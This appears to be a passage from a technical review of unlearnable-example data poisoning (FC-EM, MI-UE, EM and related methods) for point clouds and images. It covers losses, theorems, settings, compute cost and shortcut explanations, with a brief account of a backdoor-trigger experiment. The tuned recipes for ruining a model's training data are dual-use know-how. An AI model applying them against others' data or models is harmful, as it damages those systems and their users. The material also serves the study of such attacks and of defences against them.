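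Zhu and colleagues chose a batch size of 128 for this reason, noting that contrastive learning on images also uses larger batches than ordinary training. They then tested other sizes on ModelNet40 with PointNet, a standard network for point clouds. A PointNet trained on clean data classifies 90.70% of the test objects correctly.

| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
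| Clean test accuracy (%) | 29.01 | 28.57 | 27.67 | 31.73 | 36.91 |

Small batches weaken the attack surprisingly little. At a batch size of 32, nearly half the examples may have no other example of their class in the batch, yet accuracy is only 1.3 points higher than at 128. Over 200 passes through the data, an example is presumably batched with others of its class often enough. The result at 32 also shows that the code can handle examples that have no classmates in the batch, either by keeping the self-term or by skipping them.

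The poison is weaker at batch sizes of 256 and 512, even though larger batches contain more examples of each class. Zhu and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates to the surrogate. ModelNet40 has 9,843 training objects, so one pass takes about 77 batches of 128 but only about 19 batches of 512. With the same number of passes, the surrogate may learn too little to imitate a victim model well.

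MI-UE's batches of 512 work well on images, including those in CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Each CIFAR-100 image shares its batch with about five others of its class, more than FC-EM's default batch size provides on ModelNet40.

### The MI-UE loss

Zhu and colleagues adapted the collision loss to images in 2026. They arrived at it by a different route, an argument about the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, and they write it differently. With $S_j$ and $D_j$ as the same-class and other-class weights for example $j$, the loss of MI-UE (Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples) is

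$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}}(j) = \log\Big(1+\frac{D_j}{S_j}\Big) + \zeta\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in B}\|z_j-z_k\|_2\Big).$$

The first term is the collision loss in another form:

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{D_j}{S_j}\Big) = \log\frac{S_j+D_j}{S_j} = -\log\frac{S_j}{S_j+D_j}.$$

In the worked example, $D/S = 203/403 \approx 0.50$, and $\log 1.50 \approx 0.41$ as before.

This equality requires the weights to be the same in both losses. The 2026 paper describes its similarities as cosines, but its formula uses the plain inner product $z_j \cdot z_k$, which equals the cosine only when both vectors have length 1. With plain inner products, the poisoner could lower the loss without changing any angles. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies all inner products by four, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by four. In the worked example, this would reduce the loss from 0.41 to about 0.02. The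 code therefore probably scales the feature vectors to length 1 before applying the formula.

### The distance term

The second term of the MI-UE loss penalises Euclidean distance between features, with a weight $\zeta$ of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues include it to bring the features of each class closer together, but they also rely on the cosine term because of the normalisation layers mentioned earlier.

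Batch normalisation, the most common normalisation layer in image networks, shows how such layers can defeat a loss based on distance alone. For each coordinate, it subtracts the batch mean and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two examples have the values 1 and 3 in some coordinate. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the layer outputs −1 and 1. If the perturbations bring the values closer together, to 1.5 and 2.5, the standard deviation halves and the layer again outputs −1 and 1. The perturbations have halved the distance before the layer, but later layers receive the same values. Clustering survives normalisation when the classes become tight relative to the gaps between them. A loss that penalises only distance doesn't require this, because shrinking everything together satisfies it equally well.

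The printed formula also sums the distances over the whole batch, including examples of other classes. On CIFAR-10 about nine-tenths of the pairs in a batch belong to different classes, so the term as printed mostly draws different classes together and opposes the first term. The purpose Zhu and colleagues give for the term suggests a sum over the same class only. The difference may not matter much at $\zeta = 0.1$, because the term is logarithmic and halving every distance in a large batch lowers the loss by only about $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$.

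Zhu and colleagues removed each term in turn to find out which one lowers the classifier's accuracy. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent. ImageNet-subset consists of the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 9.95 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Without the distance term | 10.09 | 2.52 | 1.46 |
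| Without the similarity term | 51.65 | 26.72 | 23.38 |

The similarity term causes most of the effect. On its own, it lowers a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.45% to 10.09%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The distance term alone lowers accuracy to about 50%, which is still a loss of more than 40 points.

It is less clear whether the distance term adds anything. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images, but accuracy there is already at chance, so even a much better loss could hardly lower it further. On CIFAR-100, the term lowers accuracy from 2.52% to 1.17%, a larger change relative to the 1% expected from guessing. Zhu and colleagues call the term's benefit marginal.

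They also varied $\zeta$ on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed between 9.95% and 10.31% for every value from 0 to 1, then rose to 45.90% at $\zeta = 10$ and 45.47% at $\zeta = 100$. A large $\zeta$ evidently leaves the similarity term with little effect on the optimisation, and the attack is then almost as weak as with the distance term alone. If the code sums over the whole batch, as printed, a large $\zeta$ would also pull the features of different classes together.

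### How it differs from cross-entropy

The collision loss looks much like cross-entropy, which for an example with features $z$ and label $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot z+b_y)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k\cdot z+b_k)}.$$

Cross-entropy and the collision loss are both the negative logarithm of a share. Cross-entropy compares an example's features with the last layer's weight vectors $w_k$, whereas the collision loss compares them with the features of other examples. Once the network's weights are fixed, an example's cross-entropy depends only on that example, but its collision loss also depends on the rest of the batch.

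A network can therefore have a very low cross-entropy without tight clusters. Suppose two classes have weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and no constants, and two examples of the first class have features $(10,5)$ and $(10,-5)$. Both examples score 10 for the correct class and −10 for the other, so their cross-entropy is about two billionths. But the cosine similarity between them is $75/125 = 0.6$, the same as between the classmates at the start of the worked example. The second coordinate, where the two examples differ, doesn't affect the scores but does affect the collision loss. Scaling up both feature vectors would lower the cross-entropy further but leave the cosine similarity at 0.6.

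Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also lowers the collision loss. They trained a network with cross-entropy and recorded both losses after each pass through the data. The cross-entropy fell as usual, but the collision loss did not settle and even rose. They conclude that the two losses conflict, although both reward perturbations that make the label easy to predict.

The choice of layer may be part of the reason. For PointNet, the paper takes the features from a 1,024-number vector that summarises the whole object. Standard PointNet passes this vector through three more layers before producing class scores, so the network can still separate the classes after the layer used for the collision loss. In a ResNet-18, only one linear layer follows the features, so training with cross-entropy might cluster them more.

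FC-EM relies on the two losses being different. Training the surrogate lowers the cross-entropy but leaves the collision loss high, so the perturbations can still reduce the collision loss by moving the features, even when a distance penalty applies to every movement.

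## Computing the perturbations, and why cross-entropy fails under a distance penalty

The collision loss depends on the surrogate's feature extractor, so the poisoner needs a surrogate that resembles the victim model. The victim will train on poisoned data, and a surrogate trained only on clean data may arrange its features differently. FC-EM and MI-UE therefore alternate between updating the surrogate and the perturbations, as EM does, but they use a different loss for each update. For point clouds, Zhu and colleagues argue that the second loss stops the perturbations from shrinking to almost nothing.

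### The alternating algorithm

All perturbations start at zero. In the first half of each round, the poisoner trains the surrogate on the perturbed data, as a victim would. For each mini-batch $B$, a gradient step lowers the average cross-entropy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_\theta \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta_j),\,y_j\big).$$

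In the second half, the poisoner holds the weights fixed and draws new mini-batches. For each batch, several gradient steps lower the collision loss plus the Chamfer penalty:

$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j - \alpha_\delta \nabla_{\delta_j}\, \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{fc}}(k)+\beta\, D_c(x_k+\delta_k,\,x_k)\Big].$$

The next round continues from these weights and perturbations. MI-UE works the same way on images, but it uses its own loss instead of the bracketed expression and clips the perturbations to 8/255 instead of applying the distance penalty.

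This procedure only approximates the intended problem. Zhu and colleagues define MI-UE's surrogate as the network that best fits whatever perturbations the poisoner chooses. Solving that problem exactly would again require differentiating through the whole training run, so the algorithm holds the weights fixed during the second half. The surrogate also trains on perturbations that keep changing, whereas the victim trains only on the final ones.

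### Settings

The table compares the two collision methods with EM, using the settings that *Unlearnable Examples* gives for a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image. "Rounds" are epochs for FC-EM and MI-UE.

| | FC-EM | MI-UE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | EM on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the perturbations | Collision loss | MI-UE loss | Cross-entropy |
| Limit on the perturbations | Chamfer penalty, β = 1 | 8/255 per pixel value | 8/255 per pixel value |
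| Rounds | 200 | 100 | Until training error is below 1% |
| Gradient steps per round | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Step size | 0.015 | 0.2/255 | 0.8/255 |

EM trains its surrogate much less between updates, taking ten steps of one mini-batch each before it updates the perturbations of the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues write that the surrogate's training has to be limited because it minimises the same objective as the perturbation updates. If the surrogate already fits the images, there is little loss left for the perturbations to remove. The collision methods can presumably train the surrogate for longer, since a low cross-entropy does not imply a low collision loss.

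FC-EM's update rule is ambiguous, which matters for reproducing it. The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient itself, as in the formula above, but the list of settings describes the steps as PGD, which normally uses only the gradient's sign. A larger β changes the size of every step if the full gradient is used, but if only the sign is used, β matters only for coordinates where the penalty outweighs the collision loss and reverses the direction of movement.

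### What it costs

Computing MI-UE perturbations for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 takes about 3.6 hours on a single NVIDIA A800 GPU. Zhu and colleagues report that this is about 1.5 times as long as EM takes, which implies roughly 2.4 hours for EM. ImageNet-subset, with 130,000 larger images, takes about 45 hours even though the poisoner runs only 50 epochs.

They attribute the extra computation partly to calculating the similarities between all pairs of examples in a batch. The ten gradient steps must also account for much of the total, because each requires a forward and backward pass through the network. If both halves of a round cover the whole dataset once, 100 epochs take 1,100 such passes over the data, compared with 200 for a victim who trains for 200 epochs, as in their tests.

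The poisoner can save most of this time while weakening the attack only slightly. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18, in percent, after shorter runs. The hours are estimated by assuming that running time is proportional to the number of epochs.

| Epochs | Approximate hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.95 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 10.25 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 15.39 | 3.23 |

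In the same tests, EM lowers accuracy to 24.17% on CIFAR-10 and 2.09% on CIFAR-100. MI-UE with 50 epochs therefore takes less compute than EM and lowers accuracy further on both datasets. With 20 epochs, it still lowers accuracy more than EM on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-subset, cutting MI-UE from 50 epochs to 15 raises accuracy only from 1.03% to 1.95%.

The step size hardly matters either. Zhu and colleagues tried values from 0.1/255 to 0.8/255, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 9.93% and 10.00%. At the largest step size, a pixel value can use up its whole budget in one round, while at the smallest it needs at least eight rounds.

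### Adding a distance penalty to EM

The obvious way to adapt EM to point clouds is to keep cross-entropy in both halves and add the Chamfer penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this regularised error-minimisation, or REG-EM. It solves

$$\min_\theta\,\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\beta\, D_c(x+\delta,\,x)\Big].$$

This total can fall without any perturbation, because the surrogate can learn to classify the clean objects. Perturbations can also lower it by making the objects easier to classify, but they incur the distance penalty. A network that can fit the clean data has almost no loss left for the perturbations to remove.

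Zhu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $a$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that any surrogate can reach on the clean training data, and let $b$ be the lowest it can reach when the poisoner may also choose the perturbations freely. Then the optimal perturbations $\delta^*$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_c(x+\delta^*,\,x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{a-b}{\beta}.$$

The proof compares the optimum with one particular alternative. Take the surrogate that fits the clean data best and leave every example unperturbed. The cross-entropy is then $a$ and the penalty is zero, so the total is $a$. The optimum can't have a higher total than this, which means that

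$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta^*),\,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_c(x+\delta^*,\,x)\big]\;\le\; a.$$

The first term on the left is at least $b$, by the definition of $b$, so subtracting $b$ from both sides and dividing by β gives the bound. The proof also requires an optimum to exist. Zhu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both losses are continuous and that the sets of possible networks and perturbations are compact.

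For one kind of loss the optimal perturbation disappears altogether. A margin loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\Big(\max_{k\neq y} f_\theta(x)_k - f_\theta(x)_y,\; 0\Big).$$

If a chair scores 5 for "chair" and at most 2 for any other class, the loss is $\max(2-5,\,0)=0$, and it stays zero if the correct class's lead grows. When a network classifies every clean training example correctly, $a$, $b$ and the average distance are all zero. A Chamfer distance of zero still allows the points in a cloud to be reordered, but networks for point clouds ignore point order, so this has no effect.

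### How small is the bound?

Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so the theorem allows some perturbation, and the amount depends on the clean loss. On PointNet, FC-EM's perturbations have an average Chamfer distance of $8.4\times10^{-4}$ at β = 1. If the clean loss $a$ is 0.0001 and $b$ is zero, the optimal perturbations in penalised EM have an average distance of at most $10^{-4}$, about an eighth of FC-EM's. If $a$ is 0.01 instead, the limit is 0.01, about twelve times FC-EM's average. Zhu and colleagues find that clouds deform severely once the distance exceeds 0.001, so a limit of 0.01 would not rule out a plainly visible perturbation.

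They describe the clean loss as nearly zero in practice. The gap $a-b$ would have to be below about 0.0008 to exclude perturbations of FC-EM's size at β = 1. A gap that small is plausible for a large network trained for a long time on a fixed dataset, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it.

Zhu and colleagues also varied β between 0.1 and 10 and found that the accuracy and Chamfer distance of penalised EM hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the poison had already degenerated. However, the bound shrinks a hundredfold over this range, so perturbations close to it would have shrunk too. The nearly constant, nonzero distance suggests that something else determines it, possibly the step size. If PGD moves every coordinate by 0.015, a single step can produce a Chamfer distance of up to $13.5\times10^{-4}$. Steps this large could keep overshooting zero.

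The size of the perturbations does not fully explain why penalised EM is weak. On PointNet its perturbations are small, at $1.7\times10^{-4}$, and leave accuracy at 86.22%. On PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that also analyses small neighbourhoods of points, they are larger than FC-EM's ($13.2\times10^{-4}$ against $8.9\times10^{-4}$). Yet accuracy there is 87.52% with penalised EM and 31.12% with FC-EM, so penalised EM's perturbations do less harm for their size.

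### Why a penalty also weakens adversarial poisons

AP has a frozen surrogate, so its two halves cannot make each other redundant. A penalty weakens it in a different way. The penalised version solves

$$\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\beta\, D_c(x+\delta,\,x)\Big].$$

Suppose first that the loss is 1 when the surrogate misclassifies the example and 0 when it doesn't. Say two perturbations both make the surrogate classify a chair as a table, one at a Chamfer distance of 0.0002 and the other at 0.001. At β = 1 the first scores 0.9998 and the second 0.999, so the optimiser picks the smaller one, because once the example is misclassified, only a lower penalty can raise the score. Zhu and colleagues prove that for this loss the optimum is either the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification or one that causes none.

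This is the opposite of what AP needs, since only strong adversarial examples work as poison. Both versions in these experiments use 250 gradient steps. The later steps keep pushing the example deeper into the wrong class under a hard limit, but under a penalty they can instead move it back to the edge of that class.

The proof covers only the all-or-nothing loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the example is misclassified, by nearly one unit for each unit the wrong class adds to its lead, so the optimiser keeps moving the example until another step would add more penalty than loss. With cross-entropy, a penalty should therefore shrink the perturbation, but not always to the minimum needed for misclassification.

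The experiments on ModelNet40 fit this milder conclusion. On PointNet, the penalty reduced AP's Chamfer distance from $27.3\times10^{-4}$ to $5.5\times10^{-4}$ and raised the victim's accuracy from 69.37% to 75.32%. On DGCNN, a network that links each point to its neighbours, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. On PointNet++, accuracy fell from 89.26% to 88.11%, although the penalty made the perturbations much smaller there too.

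### Using two different losses

FC-EM keeps the penalty but relies on the difference between its two losses, which lets the perturbations pay for themselves even when the cross-entropy is already low. To make this precise, Zhu and colleagues suppose that the alternation settles at some weights $\theta^*$ and perturbations $\delta^*$. Let $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the collision loss plus the penalty, averaged over the data, and let

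$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_2(\theta^*,0)-\mathcal{L}_2(\theta^*,\delta^*)$$

be the net gain from perturbing, which is the fall in the collision loss minus the penalty. They then give a lower bound on the length of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta_i^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{L-\sqrt{L^2-8\beta\Delta}}{4\beta}.$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the collision loss can change: a perturbation of length $r$ changes it by at most $Lr$. The proof also assumes that no point moves by more than half the distance between the two closest points in its cloud. Each moved point then has its own original position as its nearest neighbour, and Zhu and colleagues take the Chamfer distance to be $2r^2$. A perturbation of length $r$ thus lowers the collision loss by at most $Lr$ and adds a penalty of $2\beta r^2$. To achieve a net gain of at least Δ, it must satisfy

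$$Lr-2\beta r^2 \;\ge\; \Delta.$$

The left side is zero when $r$ is zero, so a very short perturbation cannot satisfy the inequality. The smallest $r$ that satisfies it is the smaller root of the quadratic, which is the bound above.

With $L=\beta=1$, a net gain of 0.01 requires a perturbation of length at least 0.010, and a net gain of 0.1 requires at least 0.138. The gain is at most 0.125, reached at a length of 0.25, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the collision loss can fall. These lengths measure the perturbation of all 1,024 points in a cloud together. If every point moves equally far, a total length of 0.138 moves each point only 0.0043, in a cloud whose coordinates run from −1 to 1.

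### Some example or every example?

The theorem states its bound for $\delta_i^*$ without restricting $i$, so it appears to cover every example in the dataset. However, the proof only shows that $L\|\delta_i\|-2\beta\|\delta_i\|^2$ is at least Δ on average over the data, which means that some example must reach this value but the others may not.

Suppose a dataset has two clouds, with $L=\beta=1$. The first has a perturbation of length 0.138 and a gain of 0.1, and the second has no perturbation and no gain. The average gain is 0.05, which gives a lower bound of 0.056 on perturbation length that only the first cloud satisfies. The proof rules out all the perturbations vanishing together, which is enough to exclude the complete collapse that the corollary predicts for penalised EM with a margin loss.

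Three further points limit what can be concluded from the numbers. First, the paper defines the Chamfer distance as an average over the points, so for small movements it is $2r^2/1{,}024$, not $2r^2$. Correcting this lowers the bound of 0.138 to about 0.100 and leaves the bound of 0.010 almost unchanged. The penalty is then so weak that the bound is close to $\Delta/L$.

The proof also assumes that each example's collision loss depends only on that example's own perturbation, but an unperturbed chair's loss can fall when the features of other chairs in the batch move towards its own. The argument still works if $L$ is redefined to bound the effect of one perturbation on the total loss, but this interaction between examples is another reason not to expect every example to move.

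Finally, real FC-EM perturbations are probably too large to satisfy the theorem's assumption. An average Chamfer distance of $8.4\times10^{-4}$ means that the root-mean-square movement of the points is about 0.02 or more. For the assumption to hold, the two closest points in a cloud would then have to be at least 0.04 apart, which is unlikely among 1,024 points sampled at random from a surface.

Most of the case for FC-EM therefore rests on the size of Δ, which the theorem takes as given. Any perturbations that lower the loss must be nonzero, so the important question is whether they can lower it by much. The experiment in which the collision loss failed to settle shows that ordinary training leaves plenty of that loss for the perturbations to remove. How much they can remove for a given distance penalty depends on the network and on β, and the experiment does not establish it.

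### Adjusting the penalty during the run

A single β may suit some objects better than others. A chair whose features already lie close to those of other chairs needs little further movement, while an unusual one may need more. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which each example has its own β, starting at 1. After every epoch, the poisoner multiplies β by 1.1 for the 20% of examples with the highest collision loss and divides it by 1.1 for the rest, always keeping β between 0.1 and 10.

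The rule's stated purpose is to prioritize lowering the collision loss for examples where it is high, and staying close to the original shape for the rest. The printed rule does the opposite, because a larger β penalizes movement more heavily for the examples that still need to move. Either the words "multiply" and "divide" are swapped, or the code applies the factor to the collision loss.

Swapping the two operations would fix the direction, but most examples would then drift to the β ceiling of 10. An example that lands in the top fifth one time in five would have its β multiplied in four epochs out of five, and would reach the ceiling after about 40 of the 200 epochs. FC-EM is much weaker with β fixed at 10, which is ten times the default. Under the rule as printed, most examples would instead drift to 0.1, and fixing β at that value produces visibly deformed clouds. A threshold at the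 median would avoid the drift because an average example's β would increase as often as it decreased.

### Ideal optima and actual training

The degeneracy theorem describes the best possible combination of weights and perturbations, which an alternating algorithm may never find. Suppose that early in training, before the surrogate has learned the shapes, the perturbations provide an easy pattern for each class, and the surrogate learns to rely on it. Removing the perturbations would then eliminate the penalty but raise this surrogate's cross-entropy, so the second half of the algorithm keeps them. A surrogate trained on clean data would achieve a lower total without any perturbations, but small steps from the current weights may not lead to it.

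An experiment on images suggests that this can happen. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang and colleagues replaced EM's hard limit with a penalty equal to the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation, and kept cross-entropy in both halves. The theorem applies to this problem just as it does to penalised EM on point clouds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a penalty of about 3.0. An untrained ten-class network has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so even removing all of that loss would not offset the penalty, and a trained network has far less loss to remove. Yet the penalised perturbations were still very effective on CIFAR-10, only slightly less so than those from PGD. EM's early stopping may have helped by ending the process before the penalty could shrink the perturbations.

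A hard budget removes the degeneracy, except with the margin loss. Without a distance penalty, leaving the data unperturbed has no advantage, and a perturbation that makes the correct class slightly more certain always lowers cross-entropy. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its step size doesn't depend on how small that improvement is. The margin loss has a gradient of exactly zero once the surrogate classifies everything correctly, so it gives the optimiser no direction to move in, even without a penalty.

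EM also does poorly on point clouds under a hard limit, where no penalty can weaken cross-entropy, so degeneracy is not the main reason cross-entropy fails there. When Zhu and colleagues limited each coordinate's change to 0.08, EM lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 only from 90.70% to 82.98%, about three points further than with the penalty. The collision loss lowered it to 59.52% under the same limit. Avoiding degeneracy can therefore explain only part of the collision loss's advantage.

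## Why tight class clusters ruin generalisation

The rest of the advantage must come from what the collision loss does to the features. This is puzzling because a good classifier also has tight, well-separated class clusters. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. As Granziol (2026) summarises it in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, once a network makes almost no errors on its training data, each class's last-layer features concentrate around the class mean, and the last layer's weight vectors spread out as evenly as possible.

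With ten classes, any two of these weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −1/9. If the features line up with them, the collision loss at a temperature of 0.1 is about 0.0001. Ordinary training on clean photographs can therefore produce nearly the same arrangement that the poisoner tries to impose. Yet the clean network classifies new photographs well, while the poisoned one may do no better than guessing.

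### What produces the clusters

The content of the images produces the clusters in the clean network, but the perturbations produce them in the poisoned network, and clean test images have no perturbations.

A toy example shows how alike the two networks can look during training. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the feature is a single number

$$z = a\,c + b\,s,$$

where $c$ comes from the content of the image and $s$ from its perturbation. In class +1, $c$ varies between 0.2 and 1.8 and $s$ is always 1. Class −1 has the same values with a minus sign. If the network learns $a=1$ and $b=0$, the training features form two loose clusters around 1 and −1, and clean test images fall into the same clusters. If it learns $a=0$ and $b=1$, the training features are exactly 1 or −1, which is tighter than the content could make them. But clean test images have $s=0$, so all their features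 are 0, halfway between the clusters.

Cross-entropy does little to correct the second solution. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are equal. If the perturbation alone gives the correct class a lead of 7, the magnitude falls to 0.0009, about 550 times smaller, and the network gets almost no further signal to learn the content.

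Liu and colleagues tested whether trained networks classify images by the perturbation or by the content. They moved perturbations to other, randomly chosen images and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the perturbation's label. A ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive noise (AR) predicted the perturbation's label 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% for PIL, their own method, and 89.0% for NTGA, which computes its perturbations on a mathematical model of very wide networks. When they removed the perturbations from the training images, the same three networks classified only 11%, 22% and 31% of them correctly, which shows that they had learned little about the images' content in 100 epochs of training.

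REM, a variant of EM whose surrogate is trained to resist adversarial examples, behaved differently. When its perturbations were moved to other images, the predictions of a network trained on them followed the perturbations only 17.7% of the time. That network also classified only 20.0% of the unperturbed training images correctly, so it hadn't learned the images' content either. REM's perturbations seem to work only in combination with their own images. The test did not include FC-EM or MI-UE, so there is only indirect evidence that their clusters come from the perturbations alone.

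Backdoored networks show a similar effect in their features. Granziol added a trigger to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and labelled them as class 0. Triggered images from every other class then landed in a compact region near the class-0 cluster, and those from class 1 were visibly less scattered than clean images. The experiment used wrong labels, unlike clean-label poisoning, but it shows that a perturbation can place an image in a cluster almost regardless of its content.

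A network can also learn from the absence of a pattern. When Zhu and colleagues applied MI-UE to the airplanes in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean, accuracy on clean test airplanes fell from 95.9% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 94.3% to 95.1%. Random guessing would have classified about a tenth of the airplanes correctly, so a score of zero suggests that the missing pattern counted as evidence against "airplane".

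### Shortcuts and linear separability

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave the most influential version of the shortcut explanation in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They found that the perturbations produced by the leading methods were linearly separable, although the methods were not designed to make them so. Labelled data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every label right. For CIFAR-10, this means that one weighted sum per class of the perturbation's 3,072 numbers is enough to tell the classes apart.

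They then tried the reverse, making linearly separable noise without a surrogate network. They drew random patterns around a different centre for each class and enlarged them to the size of the image, which took 2.5 seconds for all of CIFAR-10. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.45% to 23.92%. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) measured 10.23% for the same method in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*. Linearly separable noise is therefore enough to ruin a deep network, even when it is too faint to see.

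PIL supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues compute its perturbations on a linear classifier in about 40 seconds, using a loss with two parts. One part makes the perturbation predictive of the label, and the other cancels out what the linear classifier can learn from the image itself. This surrogate has no convolutions and uses no information about the victim's architecture, yet the perturbations lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77%.

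### A separability theorem for FC-EM

Zhu and colleagues use linear separability to explain why FC-EM beats EM on point clouds. Let $\alpha$ be the lowest average margin loss that any linear classifier reaches on the clean data. Give each class a weight vector $w_k$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and suppose that no two of these vectors have a cosine similarity above $\gamma$. Their theorem states that there are perturbations with an average Chamfer distance of at most

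$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

that make the dataset linearly separable.

The proof moves each example along the weight vector of its own class, so that $\delta = r\,w_y$ for some positive $r$. This raises the correct class's score by $rd$ and any other class's by at most $r\gamma d$. The correct class gains at least $rd(1-\gamma)$ on its rivals. If the example's margin loss is $\ell$, any $r$ above $\ell/(d(1-\gamma))$ puts the correct class ahead. The squared length of the perturbation is then about

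$$r^2 d = \frac{\ell^2}{d(1-\gamma)^2} \le \frac{2\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last step uses $\ell \le 2d$, which holds when all coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Averaging over the examples gives the bound. The printed proof omits a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ when it converts $r$ into a length, but correcting this does not change the result.

Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 4 to about 1.6, so the bound implies that the data become separable at well under half the distance. But forty vectors of equal length cannot all have pairwise similarities below −1/39, so on ModelNet40 a poisoner who has already reached $\gamma=0$ can improve the bound by only another 5%.

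The argument for FC-EM is that its loss pushes the features of different classes apart, which also separates the last layer's weight vectors because they tend to line up with the features. Zhu and colleagues found that these weight vectors were less similar on average with FC-EM than with EM or penalised EM. They infer that FC-EM achieves stronger linear separability for a given Chamfer distance.

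This inference has a large gap, because the theorem is about linear classifiers that act on the raw coordinates of the points, while the measured weights act on features computed by a deep network. Reordering the points in a cloud changes the scores of a linear classifier on coordinates but not PointNet's scores. A low similarity between the rows of PointNet's last layer is therefore weak evidence about $\gamma$ for a classifier on coordinates.

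The bound also gives only an upper limit on the distance at which suitable perturbations exist. It does not show that FC-EM finds them, or that EM would need a larger distance. And it combines two quantities that may come from different classifiers, because $\alpha$ belongs to the linear classifier that best fits the clean data, and that classifier's weight vectors may not be well spread out.

Applying the theorem to features instead of coordinates would close the first gap but bring back the original puzzle, because we can't use dispersed weight vectors to tell a harmful arrangement from a healthy one. Any network that fits its training data has linearly separable features before its last layer, and under neural collapse the last layer's weight vectors are as far apart as possible.

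### Where linear separability falls short

In their 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that linear separability is an incomplete explanation. Their first objection is that a linear model should be the most vulnerable if the poison is a linear shortcut, yet it keeps most of its accuracy. A linear classifier that reaches 39.13% when trained on clean CIFAR-10 still reaches 32.09% when trained on EM and 36.60% when trained on MI-UE, which reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

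The toy example suggests why. With $a=0.1$ and $b=1$, the perturbation dominates during training. On a clean test image, the feature is $0.1c$, which is small but has the right sign. A linear model's score is a sum of this kind, so removing the perturbation leaves whatever the model has learned about the content. In a deep network, however, the intermediate layers can suppress or distort the content.

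Random shifts and flips of the training images may also be a simpler reason for the linear victims' resistance. The paper used them to train its CIFAR-10 victims, but not the linear network in its separability measurements. A linear classifier assigns a fixed weight to each pixel position, so a shift of a few pixels can spoil a pattern it could otherwise have used. Training the linear victims without shifts and flips would show how much of their resistance this explains.

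The second objection is that some effective noise isn't linearly separable. In AR noise, each pixel value is computed from its neighbours by a fixed rule that differs between classes. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear network on AR noise alone, and it fit only 42.09% of the labels, compared with 47.99% on clean images. Yet AR noise lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%.

This shows that linear separability is not necessary, but AR is still a shortcut. A convolutional filter can detect the rule between neighbouring pixels anywhere in the image, and the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on AR followed that rule almost perfectly. A two-layer fully connected network has no such filters, and it reaches 56.75% accuracy when trained on AR, against 56.15% when trained on clean data. Whether a pattern is a shortcut therefore depends on the victim network, and linear patterns are not the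 only ones that are easy to learn.

Liu and colleagues instead propose that unlearnable examples make the trained network itself behave more like a linear model, which limits what it can represent. They measure this indirectly with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes a test image by one step in the direction that raises the loss. The attack works well when the network is close to linear near the image. They perturbed half the training data with each of eight methods. An FGSM step of 1/255 reduced the resulting networks' accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more than it did for networks trained on the clean half alone.

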